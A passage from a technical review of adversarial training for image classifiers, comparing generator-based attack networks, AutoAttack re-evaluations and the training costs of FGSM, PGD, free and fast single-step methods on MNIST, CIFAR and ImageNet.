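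Hamm and Mehra tested this limit with FGSM and a generator they call an attack network. It receives the image and its true label, and has three hidden layers of 300 units. For each finished classifier they trained a new attack network. The table lists error rates in percent, so lower numbers mean a better defence:

| Classifier | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, attack network | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, attack network |
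| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 98.3 | 100.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| Many rounds of FGSM training | 35.2 | 88.7 | 58.8 | 45.4 |
| Minimax training against FGSM | 14.4 | 100.0 | 48.1 | 34.3 |
| Alternating training against attack networks | 15.8 | 3.2 | 72.1 | 23.8 |
| Minimax training against attack networks | 11.6 | 1.8 | 73.1 | 23.9 |

The MNIST results seem to favour training against generators. Classifiers trained against attack networks also resisted FGSM fairly well, while those trained against FGSM failed almost completely against attack networks. However, FGSM is a weak training attack, and the tables don't include PGD.

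On CIFAR-10, the minimax classifier's resistance to the attack network hardly carried over to FGSM. Its error against a new attack network was 23.9%, close to the 22.2% of an undefended classifier on unaltered images. Under FGSM its error was 73.1%, only slightly lower than that of an undefended classifier.

The attack network's size may explain this. Its last hidden layer has 300 units, so before any clipping its perturbations are mixtures of about 300 patterns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, about four times as many as an MNIST digit. The classifier may have learned to resist those patterns and little else. Wang and Yu's convolutional generators don't have this bottleneck, and joint training with one gave much better protection against FGSM.

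The minimax penalty reduced the problem on MNIST but didn't solve it. At a larger bound of 0.2, the error against a new attack network was 89.7% when the classifier and attack generator took turns training, and 36.4% with the penalty. On CIFAR-10 the penalty made almost no difference. Hamm and Mehra suggest training against the strongest of several kinds of attack at each step, but left this for later work because it would take so much computation.

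### Perturbations from random noise

Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, tried to get more varied perturbations by giving the generator only 640 random numbers as input, without the image, its label or any gradient. They argue that a generator conditioned on an image can settle on one subtle perturbation around that image, while random inputs lead the generator to explore more directions.

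Baytaş and Deb also changed what the two networks compete over. The classifier converts each image into a list of internal features before choosing a class. For each batch, they match the features of the altered images to those of the unaltered ones so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. This minimum is the optimal transport distance. The generator is trained to increase it, while the classifier is trained to minimise the sum of this distance and the ordinary loss on the altered images.

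These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at a bound of 8/255, beside those of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues:

| Attack | PGD training | Noise generator and distance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.25 | 94.17 |
| FGSM | 62.64 | 79.99 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 49.67 | 69.02 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.91 | 57.50 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 45.29 | 48.62 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 steps | 46.99 | 41.21 |
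| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 46.54 | 27.54 |
| AdvGAN | 84.98 | 72.44 |

The new defence beats the PGD-trained network by 19 points against 7-step PGD and by 3 points against 100-step PGD, but trails it by 19 points against the 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack. The PGD-trained network loses only about 4 points when PGD goes from 7 steps to 100. The new classifier seems to make successful perturbations harder to find without removing many of them.

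It also does worse against AdvGAN, losing 22 points while the PGD-trained network loses only 2. As in Wang and Yu's experiments, training with a generator gave less protection against a different generator than PGD training did.

The results were better on the other two datasets. Under the 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack, the new defence had an accuracy of 38.25% on CIFAR-100 and 46.33% on the SVHN house-number dataset, compared with 22.87% and 41.60% for PGD training.

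Much of the robustness comes from the distance penalty in the classifier's loss. Without it, CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD dropped from 57.50% to 24.55%, and SVHN accuracy from 60.53% to 6.66%, even though the generator was still trained to increase the distance. Baytaş and Deb didn't try the penalty with PGD examples or untrained noise, so it's hard to tell how much the generator contributes.

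### Generators that receive gradients

An earlier approach gave the generator more information. In Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, the generator's input is the gradient g of the classifier's probability for the correct class, taken with respect to the pixels. The generator can learn a more flexible rule than FGSM, including larger changes for images that are harder to attack. The two networks minimise

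```
generator      p( y | x + G(g) )  +  c · ‖G(g)‖²
classifier     ½ · L(θ, x, y)  +  ½ · L(θ, x + G(g), y)
```

where p is the classifier's probability for the correct class y. The constant c needs careful tuning. If it is too small, the generator produces huge perturbations, and if it is too large, it produces none. Wang and Yu also point out that the two networks optimise different objectives, so there is no single minimax problem behind the method.

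Training the classifier with the generator helped most clearly on unaltered images. Over 50 runs, average CIFAR-10 accuracy was 80.33% with the generator, 77.48% without a defence and about 78% after training on fast-gradient examples. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 44.32% without a defence to 50.44% with the generator. The classifiers were small and used no other regularisation, which left plenty of room for improvement.

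Lee and colleagues also report better robustness than fast-gradient training, but they tested their defence only with single gradient steps under an L2 bound. Such tests can't rule out catastrophic overfitting, so it's unclear whether the defence would withstand PGD.

In *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used a generator that receives the image, its gradient and random noise, and builds the perturbation over several passes. An extra loss rewards the generator for producing different perturbations from different noise. Their code uses ten passes, the same number of steps as Wang and Yu's PGD.

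This defence loses much less accuracy as the attack gets longer. Baytaş and Deb list its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 78.91% on unaltered images, 39.69% under ten-step PGD and 38.39% under 100-step PGD. Wang and Yu's smaller PGD-trained network scored 75.30% on unaltered images and 41.16% under ten-step PGD. Jang and colleagues' network was also small, so joint training seems to have done about as well as PGD training here. However, Jang and colleagues used test performance to decide when to stop training, which can slightly inflate the results.

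*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, also trains an attack network alongside the classifier, and in some versions that network receives gradients. This method looks stronger still. Baytaş and Deb list its best CIFAR-10 accuracies as 85.35% on unaltered images, 52.12% under 100-step PGD and 57.07% under the 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack. The last two are 7 and 11 points higher than those of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

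The gradient probably explains why these two defences hold up better than the noise generator. It carries information about the current classifier's weaknesses at each image, which a noise generator doesn't receive. But a generator that needs a new gradient for every image is closer to a learned version of PGD than to a grey-box attack.

### AutoAttack

Most of these results rely on FGSM or PGD with fixed settings, which can miss perturbations that would fool the classifier. One reason is the usual cross-entropy loss. Suppose a classifier's three highest scores are 10, 7 and 4, with the correct class first. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, but it raises the probability of the correct class from about 0.95 to a number that a computer rounds to 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD can't use it to find a perturbation.

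Croce and Hein avoid this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

```
loss  =  −( score of correct class − highest other score ) / ( highest score − third-highest score )
```

In the example, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5 before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive once the classifier picks a wrong class.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every model:

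- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because a defence that stops one kind of search may not stop another. For example, one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the targeted version.

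Of the jointly trained defences above, Croce and Hein re-tested only the one from Jang and colleagues. These are its results beside those for PGD training by Mądry and colleagues, in percent:

| Dataset | Defence | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy first reported | Under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Jang and colleagues | 98.47 | 94.61 | 87.99 |
| MNIST | PGD training | 98.53 | 89.62 | 88.50 |
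| CIFAR-10 | Jang and colleagues | 78.91 | 37.40 | 34.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |

On MNIST, the generator's 5-point lead disappeared. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 88.00%, while none of the three gradient-based attacks reduced it below 93.56%. The generator also learns from gradients, so it may have trained the classifier well against gradient-based attacks but not against perturbations that gradients rarely lead to.

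On CIFAR-10 the original figure was nearly right. It fell by 2.45 points, and the figure for PGD training fell by slightly more. The 9-point difference between the two defences can't be attributed to the generator alone, because Jang and colleagues used a much smaller network.

Baytaş and Deb published a year after AutoAttack but didn't report results against it. Their own Carlini-Wagner test already limits the true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 27.54%. Their distance measure comes from an earlier defence called feature scattering, whose robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.6% to 36.64% when Croce and Hein re-tested it. The CIFAR-100 result also looks doubtful, because the better of the two CIFAR-100 models in the 2020 re-tests had a robust accuracy of 28.42%, about 10 points less than the noise generator's defence had under Carlini-Wagner.

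Wang and Yu's CIFAR-10 classifier may also lose more accuracy under longer attacks. Its accuracy dropped from 72.81% under FGSM to 44.28% under ten-step PGD, while the PGD-trained network's dropped only from 47.63% to 41.16%. Baytaş and Deb's classifier fell steeply between FGSM and ten steps, then lost another 17 points by 100 steps. A similar further loss would erase the 3-point lead that Wang and Yu's classifier had over the PGD-trained network at ten steps.

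Even their PGD figures may be too high. Their wide PGD-trained network kept 60.15% accuracy under ten-step PGD, while Baytaş and Deb list 47.33% for Mądry and colleagues' wide network under the same number of steps. The training or the test must have differed in some important way, so comparisons within one paper are safer than those between papers.

### How the best defences compare

The strongest CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 kept 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, nearly 25 points more than Jang and colleagues' classifier. It used a variant of adversarial training with extra data. Croce and Hein found that the most robust defences were all variations on the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues or started from it.

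AutoAttack was still the standard test in 2026. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Adversarial Frontiers* as the basis of RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust models, but criticise it for not showing how close it comes to the worst possible attack. To estimate this, they combined the best results from a large pool of attacks on 30 models, over a range of perturbation bounds. Under L-infinity bounds, AutoAttack achieved at least 98% of the combined attacks' effect on every model, so its results for similar models are probably close to those of the best known attacks.

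A larger problem is that the ranking uses a single bound. When Scionis and colleagues changed the L-infinity bound on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places. The choice of bound could matter even more for jointly trained classifiers, because they tend to be very accurate on unaltered images but lose accuracy quickly as the perturbation grows. On Wang and Yu's wide CIFAR-10 network, joint training is 8 points more accurate than PGD training with no perturbation and 11 points less accurate at 8/256. The order must reverse somewhere between the two, so joint training could be the better choice against an attacker limited to very small changes.

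## Whether a generator makes adversarial training cheaper

Because AdvGAN is fast once trained, Xiao and colleagues suggested that it could "potentially accelerate adversarial training", but they didn't test this. The speedup would depend on the defender training the generator once and reusing it, but the classifier changes with every update. If the generator stays fixed, the classifier can learn to resist its perturbations while remaining vulnerable to others, as happened when Wang and Yu trained classifiers on fixed adversarial examples.

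The generator therefore has to keep learning for as long as the classifier does. The defender can no longer train it once and then make up the training time by attacking enough images, so the break-even formula doesn't apply. The generator saves time only if updating it takes less time than running PGD on each batch.

### Counting gradient steps

On CIFAR-10, Wang and Yu took five generator steps for each classifier update. On MNIST they took 25, because they found that training the generator more made the classifier more robust. Their PGD baseline took ten steps on both datasets.

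The classifier update also takes more computation in joint training, because it uses both unaltered and altered images and includes the penalty on the generator's gradient. Computing that penalty exactly would require second derivatives. Wang and Yu approximate them by shifting the generator's weights slightly and measuring how the classifier's gradient changes, which takes another pass through the classifier.

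Let c be the time for one forward and backward pass through the classifier, and g the time for one through the generator. Each classifier update on CIFAR-10 then takes roughly

```
PGD training       10c + c               =  11c
joint training     5(c + g) + 3c + g     =  8c + 6g
```

Joint training is faster only if g is less than half of c. On MNIST, the 25 generator steps bring the total to at least 28c, more than 2.5 times the total for PGD training, even if the generator takes no time.

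Wang and Yu's CIFAR-10 generator is also large. Judging by the layer sizes they list, a pass through it takes over ten times as much arithmetic as one through their smaller classifier, so joint training would take at least six times as much as PGD training. Their wide classifier is so much larger that the same generator would add relatively little, and joint training might take about 20% less arithmetic than PGD training. But PGD training made that classifier more robust than joint training did, by over 10 points.

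These are rough estimates, because GPUs process large layers more efficiently than small ones. They also leave out any trial runs to find settings that keep the two networks balanced. Wang and Yu don't report training times.

### Giving the attacker one gradient

Jiang and colleagues did measure training times. In the simplest version of their method, the attacker network receives only the image. In another version, it also receives the gradient of the current classifier's loss at that image, so it only has to learn how to turn this gradient into a strong perturbation. A third version runs the attacker network twice, with a new gradient for the second pass.

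These are the training times on CIFAR-10 and the accuracies under 20-step PGD:

| Training | Seconds per epoch, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 106.5 | – | – |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1,310.8 | 47.04% | 23.75% |
| Attacker network, image only | 293.7 | 0.01% | – |
| Attacker network, one gradient | 617.5 | 51.17% | 28.67% |
| Attacker network, two gradients | 805.1 | 54.32% | 31.03% |

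The image-only version is the closest to what Xiao and colleagues suggested. It takes less than a quarter as long as PGD training, but the resulting classifier has essentially no resistance to PGD. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Wang and Yu's classifier did much better with a generator that also received only the image, possibly because they trained the generator for longer between classifier updates.

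That extra training would use up the time saved. The attacker network adds about 187 seconds to each epoch, more than the classifier takes. With five attacker steps per classifier update, an epoch would take around 1,400 seconds, slightly longer than with ten-step PGD.

With one gradient, training takes about half as long as with PGD, and the classifier appears more robust. The CIFAR-100 comparison is fairer because Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD baseline themselves. For CIFAR-10, they took the baseline's accuracy from Mądry and colleagues, who used a different network.

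It's unclear how much of this robustness would hold under stronger attacks. When Jiang and colleagues used a smaller attacker network, an epoch took 480 seconds and the one-gradient classifier had 53.02% accuracy under PGD, but only 42.72% under a Carlini-Wagner attack. The full-size version didn't have this weakness. But when they combined their method with another form of adversarial training, they reported 73.46% accuracy under a 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack. That is about 14 points above the best CIFAR-10 result in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests, so Jiang and colleagues' attacks may have missed many successful perturbations.

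### A learned optimiser

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, kept all ten of PGD's gradients but learned the rule for using them. Their optimiser replaces PGD's fixed step with a small recurrent network that keeps a memory of ten numbers for each pixel:

```
change to the pixel     δₜ    =  tanh( V·hₜ )
updated memory          hₜ₊₁  =  tanh( U·gₜ + W·hₜ )
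```

Here gₜ is the pixel's gradient at step t and hₜ is its memory. All pixels share the weights U, V and W, so the optimiser has only 120 parameters. Xiong and Hsieh left out the usual constant terms because these would keep changing the pixel even after its gradient had fallen to zero.

The learned optimiser slows training. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 classifier, an epoch took 268.5 seconds, compared with 122.2 for PGD training. The optimiser raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 40.75% to 42.89%, and from 45.13% to 45.98% on a wider network.

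The learned optimizer might still save time if it took fewer steps. Xiong and Hsieh found that it raised the loss faster than PGD did, especially in the first few steps. At their measured speeds, four learned steps would take about as long as ten PGD steps, but they didn't train a classifier with so few learned steps.

They also timed the multi-pass generator of Jang and colleagues, which has about 500,000 parameters. Training with it took 1,972 seconds per epoch, 16 times as long as PGD training, and produced a less robust VGG-16 classifier, with 34.27% accuracy under 100-step PGD.

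### Reusing the gradient

Shafahi and colleagues considered replacing PGD with a generator and objected that training would still be slower than ordinary training. They also doubted that a generator could cover the variety of images in ImageNet. Their "free" method instead takes the pixel gradient from the backward pass that ordinary training already needs. For each batch, the method repeats these steps m times:

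1. Run the classifier on the altered images and compute both gradients in one backward pass.
2. Update the weights to lower the loss.
3. Update the perturbation to raise it, and clip it to the bound.

The next batch starts from the last perturbation. To keep the total number of updates the same, the defender makes only 1/m as many passes through the dataset. The perturbation is always one update out of date, because its gradient comes from the classifier before the latest update.

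With each batch repeated eight times (m = 8) on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 46.19%, slightly higher than the 45.29% for PGD training. Accuracy was lower with fewer repeats, at 33.20% for m = 2.

### Single-step training

*Fast is better than free* goes back to FGSM, but starts from a random point within the bound instead of from the original image:

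```
δ  =  random value between −ε and ε for each pixel
δ  =  clip( δ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y) ) )
```

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the classifier reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 6 minutes. An epoch of this adversarial training takes about as long as two epochs of ordinary training.

Most of the speed-up over earlier work came from a smaller network, a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer epochs, and lower-precision arithmetic, rather than from the attack. With the same changes, both free training and seven-step PGD training reached 45% in about 17.5 minutes, whereas the original PGD code had taken 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. A generator should therefore be compared with an efficient version of PGD training, which is a much harder baseline to beat.

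PGD training also reached higher robust accuracy when it ran for longer. It reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, while the best single-step run reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet at a bound of 2/255, single-step training took 12 hours and free training took 52, and both reached about 43% robust accuracy.

### Catastrophic overfitting and its remedies

Without the random start, the same training ended in catastrophic overfitting, with 0.00% accuracy under PGD. This also happened with a random start when α was 16/255.

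A random start may only delay the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start doesn't prevent the collapse at larger perturbation bounds.

Researchers disagree about why random starts help. *Fast is better than free* proposed that they expose the classifier to a wider range of perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues that this variety isn't crucial and that random starts help by shortening the average perturbation, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead emphasises recovery from the collapse. In its experiments, FGSM training without random starts stayed robust overall if PGD took over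 for a few batches whenever the collapse began.

Later methods try to prevent the collapse. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, looked at images whose loss falls after the attack, although the attack is supposed to raise it. A few such images appeared before the collapse, and their number then grew rapidly as robust accuracy dropped to nearly zero within 18 updates. Lin and colleagues penalise these images during training. They tested the penalty with N-FGSM, a single-step method with larger random starts, among others. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results under 50-step PGD:

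| Training | Seconds per epoch | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM with random start | 11.0 | 46.01% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 11.0 | 47.91% | 27.14% |
| N-FGSM with penalty | 11.2 | 48.31% | 28.20% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 16.4 | 45.27% | 24.32% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 59.1 | 50.67% | 29.34% |

N-FGSM with the penalty comes within 2.4 points of ten-step PGD at both bounds, in about a fifth of the time. But Lin and colleagues chose different penalty weights for each bound and dataset, and finding those weights could use up some of the time saved.

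Teymourian and colleagues avoid this tuning by using the same settings throughout. They compare the pixel gradient before the attack with the one after it. Single-step training already computes nearly everything needed for this comparison. A long step is safe when the two gradients point in similar directions, because the loss is then close to linear, and the method shortens the step when they diverge. In one FGSM run, the gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before PGD accuracy visibly separated from FGSM accuracy.

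### How the savings compare

Times from different papers aren't directly comparable because the hardware and networks differ. This table therefore compares each method with PGD training in the same paper. The last column is the difference in accuracy under PGD with 50 or 100 steps:

| Method | Dataset | Training time as a share of PGD training | Difference in robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
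| Jang and colleagues' generator, tested by Xiong and Hsieh | CIFAR-10 | 1,614% | −6.5 points |
| Xiong and Hsieh's learned optimiser | CIFAR-10 | 220% | +2.1 points |
| Jiang and colleagues' attacker network, two gradients | CIFAR-100 | 61% | +7.7 points |
| Jiang and colleagues' attacker network, one gradient | CIFAR-100 | 46% | +4.6 points |
| N-FGSM with Lin and colleagues' penalty | CIFAR-10 | 19% | −2.4 points |
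| FGSM with random start, *Fast is better than free* | CIFAR-10 | 18% | −4.6 points |
| Shafahi and colleagues' free training | CIFAR-10 | 14% | +0.9 points |

The methods that save the most time don't use an attacker network. Free training's speedup would be smaller against a faster baseline, since it took as long as PGD training once both used the improvements from *Fast is better than free*. Jiang and colleagues' method is the best argument for using an attacker network.

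### Generating training images instead of attacks

A generative model can also help by producing extra training images, while PGD still computes the attacks. Such a model learns what ordinary images look like, and this doesn't change as the classifier trains, so the defender can train the generative model once and use its images for any number of classifiers.

Training on generated images doesn't make adversarial training faster, because PGD still has to attack every image. If the defender replaces repeated images with generated ones and keeps the number of updates fixed, each update takes about as long as before, but generating the images adds time. The classifier may become more robust because it sees more varied examples. The images also need correct labels, which a generator doesn't guarantee.
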